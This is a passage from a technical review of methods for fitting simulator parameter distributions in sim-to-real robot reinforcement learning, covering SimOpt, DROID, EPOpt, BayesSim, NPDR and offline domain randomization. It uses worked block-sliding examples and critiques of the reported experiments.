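Suppose the real floor has friction 0.5, the block weighs 1 kg, and training starts from a Gaussian with mean 0.35 and standard deviation 0.05. The best push for that distribution is 1.81 N·s, which moves the real block 0.33 m. In simulators with friction 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, the same push moves the block 0.56, 0.48, 0.42 and 0.37 m. If the score is the absolute difference in distance, the scores are 0.22, 0.14, 0.08 and 0.04. At a temperature of about 0.05, a sample at 0.40 counts roughly three times as much as one at 0.35, and a sample at 0.30 counts about a fifth as much. The weighted mean of many such samples is close to 0.40.

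### Why SimOpt limits each update

The scores depend on how π_i behaves, and π_i has only learned to act in simulators from the current distribution, so it may fail in a very different one. If a robot's hand misses the drawer handle, for example, the drawer stays shut whatever its friction, and the score gives no information about friction. Chebotar and colleagues limit the KL divergence to keep the new distribution where the old policy's rollouts are still informative. The limit also protects against sampling error, because a large shift would depend on the few samples that fell far from the mean.

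For a single parameter with a fixed standard deviation σ, moving the mean by Δ gives a KL divergence of Δ²/(2σ²). With σ = 0.05 and a limit of 0.5, the mean can therefore move by at most 0.05 per update. Going from 0.35 to 0.50 takes three updates if each one moves as far as the limit allows:

| Mean friction in training | Best push | Real stopping point | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.81 N·s | 0.33 m | −0.0273 |
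| 0.40 | 1.95 N·s | 0.39 m | −0.0128 |
| 0.45 | 2.07 N·s | 0.44 m | −0.0038 |
| 0.50 | 2.19 N·s | 0.49 m | −0.0001 |

The last push is still slightly short of the ideal 2.21 N·s because the policy also has to allow for the other frictions in the distribution. If the update can also change the standard deviation, narrowing the distribution uses up part of the limit. Halving σ without moving the mean uses 0.32 of the 0.5, and afterwards the mean can move only half as far per update, so correcting the mean takes longer if the distribution narrows too early.

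This caution isn't really necessary for the block, since an engineer could calculate the friction from the first push. But the limit was loose in the robot experiments too. Chebotar and colleagues set it to 1.0 per update and ran 3 updates per round in one task and 20 in the other, all with the same real rollouts and the same policy. If the spread stays fixed, a limit of 1.0 lets the mean move by 1.4 standard deviations per update, so 20 updates could move it by up to 28 before the robot collected new data. The limit steadied each update but did little to keep the distribution close to the one the old policy was trained on over a whole round. Chebotar and colleagues do not report a run without the limit.

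### Results on two robots

In each round, the robot made only 3 real rollouts, and each update used 9,600 simulated samples, one for each of 150 simulated robots on each of 64 graphics processors.

The peg task used a two-armed ABB Yumi, and each round included about seven minutes of policy training. The first policy missed the hole. After one round of SimOpt, the peg came much closer but did not go in. After two rounds, which used six real rollouts in total, the policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. The parameter distribution changed most in the rope's properties and the scaling of the robot's commands.

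In the drawer task, a Franka Panda arm had to grasp a handle and pull. The first policy reached the handle but tilted the gripper, so one finger pushed on the handle from below and the grip opened. One round of SimOpt, with 3 real rollouts and 192,000 simulated ones, corrected the tilt. The new policy opened the drawer in all 20 trials, though so few trials leave some doubt about its true success rate.

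The method also handled large errors in the starting distribution in simulated tests with the cabinet shifted by 15 and 22 cm. In those tests, starting each policy from the previous round's network reduced training in later rounds from 200 iterations to 10.

These results show that updating improved on the initial distributions, though Chebotar and colleagues describe the first policies' failures without giving their success rates. They compared SimOpt with fixed, wide randomization only in simulation. On the real robots, they did not test a carefully tuned fixed distribution or a single set of parameter values fitted to the same rollouts. Most of the benefit could therefore have come from moving the mean, and how much the learned spread contributed is unclear.

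In a later benchmark, *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark*, Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues (2022) tested SimOpt and three other methods on four simulated walking and running tasks, with a second simulator as the target. They found that the quality of the current policy limited the methods that collect new data in each round, which suggests a weakness in the loop itself. For example, if a robot arm has learned only to wave through the air, its rollouts contain no contact, so the next update has little information about friction.

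### How the discrepancy decides the answer

If the simulator could reproduce the real rollouts exactly, any sensible discrepancy measure would be lowest at parameters that produce an exact match. In practice some error always remains, and the choice of measure determines how heavily the search penalizes each kind of error.

Suppose the simulator sets the block's mass to 1 kg, but the real block's mass is 0.9 kg and the floor's friction coefficient is 0.5. A push of 2 N·s makes the real block slide 0.50 m in 0.45 s. No friction coefficient in the simulator reproduces both measurements. A value of 0.405 gives the right distance and 0.45 gives the right time, but neither is the true coefficient. A search over friction will settle at or between these values, depending on how it weights distance and time. If the task is to make the block stop at 0.50 m, matching distance happens to give exactly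 the right push. Matching time gives a push of 2.10 N·s, which makes the real block stop at 0.56 m.

Chebotar and colleagues gave the position of the peg or drawer a weight of 1.0, and gave the joint angles 0.05 in the peg task and 0.5 in the drawer task. These choices are reasonable, because a small error in the peg's position can decide whether it enters the hole. However, the weights come from the engineers' judgement, and Chebotar and colleagues do not report how other weights would have changed the learned distributions.

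The choice between L1 and L2 can matter just as much. Suppose 60% of pushes meet friction 0.5 and 40% meet 0.4. The single friction value with the lowest average absolute error in distance (L1) is 0.5, because the median minimises absolute error. The value with the lowest average squared error (L2) is 0.45, a friction that no push meets. If the two frictions are equally common, every value from 0.4 to 0.5 minimises the average absolute error.

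Engineers have several ways to adapt the discrepancy to a particular system:

- **Bounding large errors.** A simulated boat with slightly wrong parameters drifts further and further from the recorded path, and the late errors can swamp everything else. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* (2026), on autonomous surface vessels, converts errors into similarity scores between 0 and 1. But all very poor matches then score close to 0, which gives the search little direction far from a good setting.
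- **Aligning the timing.** Smoothing over time, as in SimOpt, keeps a small delay from looking like a large error. It would be a poor choice if delay were one of the parameters to learn.
- **Learning the discrepancy.** Chebotar and colleagues suggest training a classifier to distinguish simulated from real observations. This could replace weights set by hand, but the classifier might also pick up on differences that have no effect on the task, such as sensor noise.

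### DROID and matching forces

A robot that follows a fixed path accurately will produce almost the same joint angles whether a door is stiff or loose, but the torques it needs will differ. *DROID* (Tsai, Xu and colleagues, 2021) therefore compared joint torques. A person guided a Franka arm once to open a cabinet door, and the robot then repeated the motion ten times while sensors recorded the torque at each of its seven joints. A simulated arm followed the same path under different parameter settings. Each setting's score was the difference between simulated and real torques, averaged over the ten recordings, plus a penalty of 10 if the simulated robot failed to open the door.

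DROID searches with the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which draws candidates from a Gaussian, ranks them by score and moves the mean toward the best ones. It also stretches the covariance along directions that have recently brought improvement and shrinks it along others. Tsai and colleagues drew 30 candidates per iteration and kept the best five. Doubling every score would not change the update, because CMA-ES uses only the ranking. Unlike SimOpt's update, CMA-ES has no explicit KL limit. It doesn't need one to protect a policy here, because the robot follows a fixed path during the search and policy training starts only afterward.

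Tsai and colleagues then trained three policies with each of three sets of parameters and tested every policy ten times on the real door. A trial counted as a success if the door opened by more than 30°:

| Training parameters | Success rate | Average opening |
|---|---|---|
| Initial distribution | 20% | 22.4° |
| Mean of the fitted distribution only | 86.7% | 42.2° |
| Whole fitted distribution | 80% | 45.4° |

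Fitting the parameters clearly helped, but adding the fitted spread had no clear effect. With the spread, there were two fewer successes in 30 trials and the average opening was slightly larger, but the angles within each group had a standard deviation of 11° to 14°. Tsai and colleagues argue that randomization matters more at larger angles, where contact forces are greater. That is plausible, but the difference is too small to settle the question.

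Some of the fitted values were also unrealistic. The door's knob weighed 0.199 kg, but *DROID*'s average fitted mass for it was 1.98 kg. When the researchers added one and then two springs to the hinge, the fitted stiffness rose, as it should, from 0.002 to 1.06 and then 1.24. But the fitted mass of the knob also rose, to 2.31 and then 3.99 kg, although the knob had not changed. The fitted mass was evidently compensating for some other error. The resulting simulator was still much better for training than the initial one.

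### Why the fitted spread does not measure uncertainty

Neither search procedure justifies reading the final covariance as a measure of how well the data determine the parameters.

In a SimOpt update, the policy and the real rollouts are fixed, so each ξ has a fixed expected score. The objective is the average of those scores under the distribution. An average can't be lower than the lowest score, so putting all the probability on the setting with the lowest score is always optimal. The KL limit slows this collapse and stopping early prevents it, but the objective does not reward spread. Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, likewise warn that squared-error losses can make distributions collapse to single values.

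This happens even when the real parameter varies. On the floor where half of all pushes have friction 0.4 and half have 0.5, the correct training distribution puts half its weight on each value. Its average squared discrepancy is 0.0052, because the friction differs in half of the pairs of simulated and real pushes. Putting all the weight on 0.44 gives only 0.0026, so the method ranks a single wrong value above the correct distribution.

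The REPS update resembles Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old distribution by the likelihood of the data, but it does not generally produce a Bayesian posterior. With a squared-error score and Gaussian measurement noise of standard deviation s, the two calculations would be identical for one measurement if η were 2s². SimOpt instead chooses η to satisfy the KL limit, which does not depend on sensor noise. Running 20 updates on the same three rollouts also counts the same evidence 20 times.

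Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki point out that DROID optimizes only the means of its parameter distribution and takes the standard deviations from CMA-ES, its search algorithm. CMA-ES samples the next parameters to try from a Gaussian that narrows as the search converges, so stopping after fewer iterations would leave a wider training distribution even with the same data. A hundred recordings would give the same spread as ten if the average score at each parameter setting stayed the same, although a hundred contain more information.

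The shape of the covariance can still be informative, as with the correlation between compliance and damping in the peg task. But the width needs separate justification, either from a statistical model of the data or from tests of the policies it produces.

### Fitting single values with the same search

One response is to keep only the best-fitting parameter value and add a hand-set range afterwards if the policy needs it. This has become common as graphics processors have made it practical to run thousands of simulations in parallel. Shin and colleagues note that recent work favours sampling-based search over differentiating through the simulator, because differentiation relies on smoothed models of contact.

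Most of the design effort now goes into stopping parameters from compensating for one another. For a real BlueBoat, *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* first estimates physical values from measurements, then runs CMA-ES within 30% of them in 256 parallel simulations. It replays commands from four real trials one after another and locks each group of parameters once fitted. This prevents later groups from undoing earlier fits, but it also preserves early mistakes, and later parameters may shift to compensate for them.

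*X2Real* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose robot policies, fits only the stiffness and damping gains of the simulated arm's controller. It compares the path of the robot's hand in simulation with its path in reality, then checks the fit on a recording it did not use for fitting.

A penalty can also hold parameters near their starting values. *Adaptive-MHE* (2026) gives the following objective for SPI, the fitting procedure in SPI-Active:

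J(ξ) = Σ_clips Σ_t ‖x_t,real − x_t,sim(ξ)‖²_W + ‖ξ − ξ₀‖²_V.

Here x is the robot's state, ξ₀ is the initial estimate, and W and V are weights. If two parameters have overlapping effects, the first term may be nearly the same for many combinations, and the second term then selects the combination closest to ξ₀. This makes the answer stable but does not make it correct if ξ₀ is wrong.

Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, tested whether a close fit leads to good transfer, using 49 combinations of stiffness and damping gains in the controller of a real Franka arm. For each combination, the arm followed a slow sinusoidal motion for four seconds, and CMA-ES ran for 200 iterations to fit friction, damping and other properties of each motor. To capture oscillations, they scored each fit by the squared difference between the Fourier transforms of the simulated and real motions.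 However, if the transforms keep their phases and all frequencies have equal weight, this score is proportional to the ordinary squared error over time, by Parseval's theorem.

The fit was best for stiff, heavily damped controllers, with less than a tenth of the error of the other settings. Yet policies trained in those simulators behaved least like they did in simulation when run on the real arm. When the task was to move the joints to target angles, the average trajectory error was 0.043 for these controllers and 0.010 for the rest. Randomizing the fitted parameters by 10% did not remove the difference, with errors of 0.060 and 0.018.

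The main failure was rapid oscillation, which did not appear when the same controllers followed smooth commands. Bronars and colleagues suggest that stiff, damped controllers hide effects such as joint flexibility during a smooth test motion, so the fit looks good. A learned policy reacts to every small deviation, and a stiff controller turns those reactions into large torques. In support of this explanation, reducing the policy's rate from 100 to 10 commands per second, which gives the joints more time to settle, cut the share of rollouts with oscillation from 21.8% to 5.0% across all the gain settings.

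The experiment shows that an engineer should not choose between controllers by their fitting error on a smooth test motion. A better check is to run the trained policy on the real robot and compare those rollouts with simulation, because the policy's reactions can trigger effects that the test motion did not. The experiment does not show that a worse fit would have helped any one controller, since it compares different controllers, each with its own fitted simulator.

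## Updating the distribution by Bayesian inference

The width of a distribution fitted by trajectory matching says little about how well the data determine the parameters. Bayesian inference is designed to provide that information, because the posterior stays wide if many settings explain the data equally well. For a real rollout τ_real, Bayes' rule is

p(ξ | τ_real) ∝ p(τ_real | ξ) p(ξ).

The prior p(ξ) is the distribution before the data arrive. The likelihood p(τ_real | ξ) is how probable the recorded rollout would be if ξ were the true setting. The symbol ∝ means that the products of likelihood and prior must still be rescaled to add up to 1. The posterior then serves as p_φ(ξ) in the next round of training.

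### One slide of the block

Suppose the friction is 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, and all four values are equally likely at first. A push of 2 N·s moves the 1 kg block 0.41 m, measured with Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 0.05 m. The likelihood of each friction value is proportional to exp(−(0.41 − d)² / (2 × 0.05²)), where d is the distance in metres that the formula predicts for that value.

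| Friction μ | Predicted distance | Relative likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.68 m | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 m | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 m | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 m | 0.38 | 0.25 |

A friction of 0.6 keeps more probability than 0.4 because the predicted distances are closer together at high friction, which makes neighbouring values harder to tell apart. After three more slides of 0.41 m, the probability that the friction is 0.5 would rise to 0.98.

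The best push for this posterior is 2.22 N·s. On a real floor with friction 0.5, it stops the block within half a centimetre of the 0.50 m target, while the policy trained on the equal-weight prior stopped it at 0.39 m. But the measurement was lucky. If noise had shortened it to 0.36 m, the posterior would have put probability 0.59 on a friction of 0.6 and 0.40 on the true value. The resulting push of 2.32 N·s would have sent the block 0.55 m, for a return of −0.0024. That is still much better than the −0.0113 earned by the policy trained on the prior, partly because the posterior kept substantial probability on the true friction.

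### Weighted samples in EPOpt

With only four candidates, an engineer can calculate every likelihood. With continuous parameters there are infinitely many settings, so EPOpt works with a random sample of them. Its update, as Rajeswaran and colleagues describe it, has three steps:

1. Draw settings ξ_1, …, ξ_M from a sampling distribution p_S(ξ).
2. Give each one the weight

   w_i ∝ p(ξ_i) / p_S(ξ_i) × Π_t p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, ξ_i),

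   where s_t and a_t are the recorded state and action at step t of the real rollout.
3. Fit a new Gaussian to the weighted settings.

The product over t is the likelihood. Each factor is the probability of a recorded change of state in simulator ξ_i, given the action just taken. The ratio p/p_S corrects for drawing settings from p_S instead of the prior p. If p_S draws settings from some region twice as often as the prior would, each of those settings gets half the weight.

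In the adaptation experiment, the torso mass and ground friction of a simulated hopper were unknown, and their true values lay very far from the bulk of the prior, so Rajeswaran and colleagues drew the settings from a uniform distribution. Each round added one rollout from the target hopper. After 5 rollouts the policy's return exceeded 2,500, which roughly means the hopper moved forward for the whole episode without falling. After 10 rounds the distribution closely matched the target, and 11 rollouts were enough for a good policy. Training a randomly initialized network directly on the target, without a model, would have taken more than 20,000 rollouts to reach the same level.

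That comparison includes only rollouts on the target. EPOpt also used 240 simulated rollouts for every policy update, so it saves real data but not computation. The target was itself a simulator, and only two of its parameters were unknown.

Rajeswaran and colleagues acknowledge that sampling takes much more computation as the number of parameters grows. If the plausible values cover a tenth of each parameter's range, one uniform sample in 100 is plausible with two parameters, but only one in ten billion with ten. Sampling from the prior is faster than uniform sampling if the prior gives the true setting a reasonable probability, but otherwise it fails.

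Long rollouts make the problem worse, because each setting's weight is multiplied by a likelihood at every step. In the hopper task a rollout has up to 1,000 steps. If each step is 1% more likely under one setting than under another, the first setting gets about 21,000 times the weight after 1,000 steps, and a handful of samples can then determine the whole Gaussian. That concentration is justified if the noise at each step is independent and the simulator is right, but otherwise it produces false confidence.

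### Why most simulators have no usable likelihood

EPOpt needs the probability of each recorded transition, but a physics simulator normally produces only a trajectory for a given setting ξ, not its probability. If the simulator is deterministic, an engineer has to add a model of the noise. If it contains random events or hidden quantities, such as the bend of a rope, computing the likelihood explicitly would mean integrating over all the trajectories the simulator could generate at that setting, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out.

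Likelihood-free inference, also called simulation-based inference, replaces this calculation with simulation. Its simplest version, rejection sampling, is the basic form of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). It draws ξ from the prior, simulates a rollout and keeps ξ if the result is close enough to the real data. For the block, suppose that each simulated slide includes the measurement noise and that the method keeps every friction value whose slide ends within 0.01 m of 0.41 m. It keeps about 6% of the simulations, and the distribution of the kept values almost exactly matches the posterior above.

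This becomes impractical when each simulation has to match more measurements. If ten independent measurements each had a 6% chance of matching, fewer than one simulation in a trillion would match all ten. A looser tolerance keeps more simulations but makes the posterior less precise.

### How BayesSim learns the posterior

BayesSim uses all of its simulations, including those that look nothing like the real rollout. Ramos and colleagues build on a method that Papamakarios and Murray published in 2016, which trains a neural network to predict the parameters from the trajectory. The network's output is a probability distribution instead of a single guess. The procedure is as follows:

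1. Draw N settings ξ_n from a proposal distribution p̃(ξ), which may differ from the prior.
2. Run a policy in the simulator at each setting, and reduce each rollout to a short list of numbers x_n.
3. Train a network q_w(ξ | x), with weights w, to give high probability to the settings that produced the rollouts. This means maximizing

   L(w) = (1/N) Σ_n log q_w(ξ_n | x_n).

4. Run the same policy on the real system, reduce its rollout to x_real in the same way, and feed this into the network.
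5. Correct for the proposal:

   p̂(ξ | x_real) ∝ [p(ξ) / p̃(ξ)] q_w(ξ | x_real).

Suppose thousands of slides of the block are simulated, with each friction equally likely. Of the slides that end near 0.41 m, about 9% have friction 0.4, 66% have 0.5 and 25% have 0.6. These proportions are the posterior, and a network has to reproduce them to maximize L(w). If half of the simulations had used friction 0.6 and a sixth had used each of the others, the proportions would have been 6%, 44% and 50%. Dividing each proportion by that friction's share of the proposal and rescaling the results to sum to 100% recovers 9%, 66% and 25%.

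The network in BayesSim is a mixture density network, so its output is a weighted sum of Gaussians:

q_w(ξ | x) = Σ_k α_k(x) N(ξ | ξ̄_k(x), Σ_k(x)).

The weights α_k, means ξ̄_k and covariances Σ_k depend on x. Each Gaussian can represent a different explanation of the data. Ramos and colleagues used diagonal covariances, which treat the parameters as independent within each Gaussian, so representing a correlation between two parameters takes several Gaussians placed along a sloped line. *A Bayesian Treatment of Real-to-Sim for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2021) uses full covariances, so a single Gaussian can represent the correlation.

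With a uniform prior and a Gaussian proposal of mean ξ̄_0 and covariance Σ_0, the correction has an exact solution. Each component becomes a Gaussian with

Σ′_k = (Σ_k⁻¹ − Σ_0⁻¹)⁻¹ and ξ̄′_k = Σ′_k (Σ_k⁻¹ ξ̄_k − Σ_0⁻¹ ξ̄_0),

and the weights α_k change too. Suppose the proposal for friction has mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.10, and the network returns a component with mean 0.48 and standard deviation 0.05. The correction moves the mean to 0.51 and widens the standard deviation to 0.058, because part of the network's answer came from where the simulations were, not from the data. The formula breaks down if a component is wider than the proposal. A standard deviation of 0.12 would give a negative variance.

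### What BayesSim's experiments found

Ramos and colleagues first tested whether the posterior recovers the true parameters. They ran a simulator 10 times with hidden true parameters and averaged the summaries to stand in for real data. The score, where higher is better, is the log posterior density at the true value, averaged over five repetitions. The table shows six of their eleven parameters. The second column gives the uniform prior's score, which follows from the width of its range.

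| Parameter | Uniform prior | Rejection ABC | 2016 method | BayesSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction, sliding a puck | 0.11 | 1.01 | 1.61 | 2.39 |
| Friction, pushing an object | 0.11 | 1.33 | 2.01 | 2.42 |
| Hopper friction | 1.61 | 3.03 | 3.15 | 2.62 |
| Mass of a pole on a cart | −0.64 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Length of the same pole | −0.64 | −0.34 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| Second link length, two-link pendulum | 0.00 | −0.52 | −0.70 | −0.15 |

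For the sliding puck, BayesSim's posterior is about ten times as dense at the true friction as the prior. The other results in the table are weaker. At the true pole length, the posterior is hardly denser than the prior, probably because a longer, lighter pole behaves much like a shorter, heavier one. For the link length, every method gave the true value a lower density than the uniform prior did. The BayesSim column shows the version that feeds the trajectory summary through random Fourier features, which are fixed sine and cosine functions. This version beat the 2016 method on seven of the eleven parameters. A second version, which uses an ordinary neural network, also had mixed results.

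Policies trained on the posteriors did better than those trained on the priors. On the cart-pole task, the posterior gave higher rewards, particularly at the true parameter values, and the results varied less between training runs. In the one-shot sliding task, where uniform randomization did very poorly, the posterior raised the reward near the true friction. These gains were all measured in sim-to-sim tests, where some parameter setting was certain to reproduce the data. Ramos and colleagues also compared the posterior only with the wide prior, so a single well-fitted friction value might have done as well in the sliding task.

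### What the trajectory summaries lose

BayesSim reduces a rollout, which can contain thousands of numbers, to three kinds of summary. It computes the change in each state variable from one step to the next, then records the average of these changes, their variance, and the sum over time of each change multiplied by each action. With four state variables and one action, this gives 12 numbers, however long the rollout lasts.

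Ramos and colleagues call these sufficient statistics. The term means that the summary keeps all the information about the parameters. They do not show this, and it is unlikely to hold in general. The average change, for instance, depends only on the first and last states. If a block starts and ends at rest, its average change in speed is zero whatever its mass, so only the other summaries can carry information about the mass. Shuffling the steps of a rollout, while keeping each action beside its change of state, alters none of the 12 numbers, so they cannot be used to detect a rise in friction as a motor warms up during the run.

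Losing information normally widens the posterior, which correctly reflects the greater uncertainty, but the inference can't distinguish settings that a policy might need to treat differently. Averaging the summaries of 10 rollouts has a similar effect. If the network was trained on single rollouts, as the paper's description suggests, it treats the average as one rollout and returns a wider posterior than the data justify.

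Ramos and colleagues were wary of the alternative, which is to learn the summaries. The network that produces them is trained mostly on simulated trajectories, so it may rely on quirks of the simulator that real recordings don't have.

### Inference during policy training

BayesSim also needs a policy that already moves the system in informative ways. *Online BayesSim for Combined Simulator Parameter Inference and Policy Improvement* (Possas, Barcelos et al., 2020) introduces a method that improves the policy and the posterior together. Each iteration draws a parameter setting from the current distribution, runs the policy in simulation, and takes one training step on the policy and one on the mixture network. It then runs the policy on the target system and replaces the distribution with the new posterior. The method also replaces the hand-made summaries with a recurrent neural network that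 processes the rollout step by step.

In sim-to-sim tests, online BayesSim had the highest score on five of seven sets of parameters, with 4.66 against BayesSim's 2.68 for cart-pole length and mass. Possas and colleagues also tested it on a real wheeled robot that turns by skidding. They estimated the wheel radius, the distance between the wheels and the position of the point about which the robot turns. As the posterior improved, the robot overshot its circular path less often. This shows that the inference can help on hardware, but the robot was driven by a predictive controller, which simulates possible movements and chooses among them at each moment, so the experiment did not test a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

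Muratore, Gruner and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Posterior Domain Randomization*, tested a learned policy on a real machine. Their method, NPDR, replaces the mixture of Gaussians with a normalizing flow, a network that bends a simple distribution into a complicated one through a series of reversible steps. Reversibility allows the network to calculate the exact density at any point. NPDR works in rounds and simulates new rollouts from the latest posterior, so later simulations concentrate on plausible settings. It also moves the correction for the proposal into the training loss:

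loss = − Σ_n log [ (1/Z) × (p̃(ξ_n) / p(ξ_n)) × q_w(ξ_n | x_n) ],

where Z rescales the product so that it is a proper distribution. The product describes which settings should appear among simulations drawn from the proposal. Once it fits them, q_w alone is the posterior, with no division afterwards and no risk of a negative variance.

In the first hardware test, a robot played mini golf with ten unknown parameters, including the ball's radius and bounce and the positions and angles of two rails. The robot used a hand-tuned stroke, so this tested only the inference. Simulations with parameters drawn from NPDR's posterior had a trajectory error of 0.007, against 0.022 for BayesSim and 0.086 for the initial values. These figures come from the best run of each method, so they may overstate how well both methods usually perform.

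The second was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns an arm horizontally to swing up a pole hinged to its end and balance it. The policy was a controller with a fixed structure and learned settings. Muratore, Gruner and colleagues trained five policies with each method and ran each one 10 times on the real pendulum, counting a return above about 1,400 as a success:

| Source of the training parameters | Return in simulation | Return on the real pendulum |
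|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's data sheet | 2,130 ± 50 | 110 ± 33 |
| Bayesian linear regression | 2,050 ± 300 | 328 ± 144 |
| BayesSim | 131 ± 357 | 1,110 ± 760 |
| NPDR | 934 ± 935 | 2,020 ± 180 |

The two sets of policies with the highest simulated returns failed on the real pendulum, so choosing by simulated return would have selected the worst ones. NPDR's advantage over BayesSim is large, although their trajectory errors were fairly close (0.263 and 0.295). Muratore, Gruner and colleagues attribute this advantage to NPDR's better inference method and to training each policy to convergence before the next real rollout. But they had already changed online BayesSim to train this way too, so the inference method is the more likely cause.

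The experiment shows that NPDR's posterior was much better than the data sheet's values, but not that it was better than ordinary domain randomization, because the comparison does not include a policy trained on a fixed, hand-set range. None of the sampled settings reproduced the pendulum's motion between the third and fourth seconds, which suggests that the simulator was misspecified.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

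Recent work on Bayesian inference for robot simulators addresses two weaknesses of these methods, the fixed prior range and the small number of parameters.

If the true value lies outside the range, the posterior concentrates at the nearest edge and can look very certain. In the block example, if the candidate frictions were only 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a single slide of 0.41 m would give 0.4 a probability above 99.99%, although the true value is 0.5. Kamaras, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2025) study this problem in *Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real*. When they excluded the true values of two of the four unknown rates in a simulated predator-prey model, the estimates of the other two were also wrong.

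A very wide range includes settings at which the simulation fails, and in the predator-prey model it also made the inference less reliable. Kamaras and colleagues therefore start with a moderate range and use the posterior to decide where to extend it. One of their three rules for doing this, EDGE, is based on how much of the posterior lies close to each end of the range. They used the approach on a real robot that whips a soft strand at a stack of cubes to knock off the top one. They report that the approach distinguished the strands' length and stiffness more finely and made the resulting policies more robust.

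However, their procedure as written collects one real rollout, uses it in every round, and multiplies each round's posterior into the next. Like SimOpt's repeated updates, this counts the same evidence more than once. Updating the block's posterior a second time with the same slide would raise the probability of friction 0.5 from 0.66 to 0.86. This repetition may cause some of the false certainty at the edge of a range. NPDR avoids the problem by correcting every round back to the original prior.

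The second weakness is scale. Yu and Liu (2025), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, infer up to 39 physical parameters, together with a much larger set of variables for errors in the simulator and in the robot's map of its surroundings. They use conditional flow matching, which turns random noise into samples from the posterior. Take a sample of Gaussian noise ξ(0) and a simulated setting ξ(1), and join them with a straight line:

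ξ(k) = (1 − k) ξ(0) + k ξ(1), for k from 0 to 1.

The velocity along this line is ξ(1) − ξ(0). A network learns to predict it from the current point, the value of k and the rollout that the setting produced. Many lines cross at each point, so the network learns their average velocity. To sample from the posterior, the method starts with new noise, gives the network the real rollout and follows the predicted velocities from k = 0 to k = 1. Unlike a normalizing flow, the network does not need reversible steps.

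The robot retrains its policy only when it detects an anomaly that suggests the policy is about to fail. Yu and Liu report that their method calibrates more precisely than established methods on several robots. They also report real runs in which a vehicle with a broken wheel axle crossed snowy ground. Those runs used both the physical parameters and the error terms, so they don't show how much the posterior over the physical parameters contributed.

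Flow matching is closely related to diffusion models, which add noise to samples in small steps and train a network to reverse the process. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (Rosso and Mayo, 2025) argues that diffusion suits posteriors with sharp or multiple peaks and data with gaps or irregular timing, which normalizing flows handle poorly. Drawing each sample often takes more computation, and robustness to a misspecified simulator remains an open problem. The review covers scientific modelling in general, so its conclusions still need testing on robots. *ASBI* (2025) addresses the choice of real data by looking for informative measurements with which to tune a black-box simulator.

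### When several peaks are useful

Ramos and colleagues present BayesSim's ability to represent several peaks as a main advantage over SimOpt's single Gaussian. Such a posterior occurred in the mini-golf test, where a rail could have either of two angles and both NPDR and BayesSim gave each angle its own peak. A single Gaussian over both would centre on an angle between them that the data rule out.

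Often, though, the plausible settings form one continuous ridge. In a simulated pendulum, Muratore, Gruner and colleagues found a curved band of masses and lengths with nearly the same mass times length squared. The block's two indistinguishable settings, 1 kg with friction 0.4 and 0.8 kg with friction 0.625, lie on a similar ridge and give a slide of 0.51 m. The setting halfway between them gives 0.49 m, so a Gaussian tilted along the ridge is a good approximation. A Gaussian that treats mass and friction as independent is much worse, because it also includes 0.8 kg with friction 0.4, where the block slides 0.80 m. Here, representing the correlation matters more than representing extra peaks, and SimOpt's full covariance can already represent it.

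Even two real peaks may not change the policy. If the friction is either 0.4 or 0.5, with equal probability, the best single push is 2.07 N·s. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation peaks at 0.45, a friction the floor cannot have, but it leads to the same push to two decimal places. The peaks become useful if the policy gets a second attempt, because the second push can be matched to the friction identified from the first slide.

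Neither BayesSim nor NPDR compares its policies with one trained on a single Gaussian fitted to the same data, so their results do not show how much the posterior's extra peaks contributed to the return. That comparison would be most informative on a task where the plausible parameter settings require different actions and the robot can tell the settings apart while it is running.

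## Fitting the distribution to logged data by maximum likelihood

Offline domain randomization fits a distribution over simulator parameters to recordings of the real system made before training. It finds the distribution under which the recordings are most likely, then trains a policy on simulators drawn from it, with no new real runs. The method fits the distribution's spread as well as its centre, so it can represent friction that varies across a floor. A posterior over a single friction value would keep narrowing as more data are collected and would never represent that variation.

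Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, later retitled *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, write the objective as

max over φ of Σ_i log E_{ξ ∼ p_φ(ξ)} [ p(s′_i | s_i, a_i, ξ) ].

Each recorded transition i consists of a state s_i, an action a_i and the next state s′_i. The expectation is the probability of that next state when the simulator's parameters come from p_φ. The distribution p_φ is Gaussian, so φ consists of its mean and covariance. The formula has no prior, unlike Bayes' rule.

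### A floor with two frictions

Suppose half of the floor's patches have friction 0.4 and half have 0.6, and each slide of the 1 kg block stays on one patch. A push of 2 N·s then moves the block 0.51 m or 0.34 m. Each slide counts as one transition, and the measurement error is 2 cm.

As on the earlier floor with frictions of 0.4 and 0.5, Bayesian inference with one unknown friction settles on the value that gives the average distance, here about 0.48. The maximum-likelihood fit can explain the two distances by two different frictions, so it keeps a wide distribution. After 100 slides, the results are roughly these:

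| Floor | Posterior over one friction | Fitted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 everywhere | 0.50 ± 0.002 | 0.50, with a spread usually below 0.01 |
| Patches of 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.48 ± 0.002 | 0.50 ± 0.10 |

The posterior is equally narrow on both floors, while the fitted spread shows which floor has varying friction. But the fitted spread does not measure uncertainty in the friction estimate. After four slides on the uniform floor, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.012, yet the fitted spread is exactly zero in about 74% of such data sets because the four distances scatter by less than the assumed 2 cm. An engineer with little data could therefore train a policy on a single, slightly wrong friction value.

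### One draw per transition, one draw per episode

The formula averages over ξ separately for each transition, whereas training usually draws one ξ per episode and holds it fixed. To match training, the fit would have to use the same ξ for a whole rollout:

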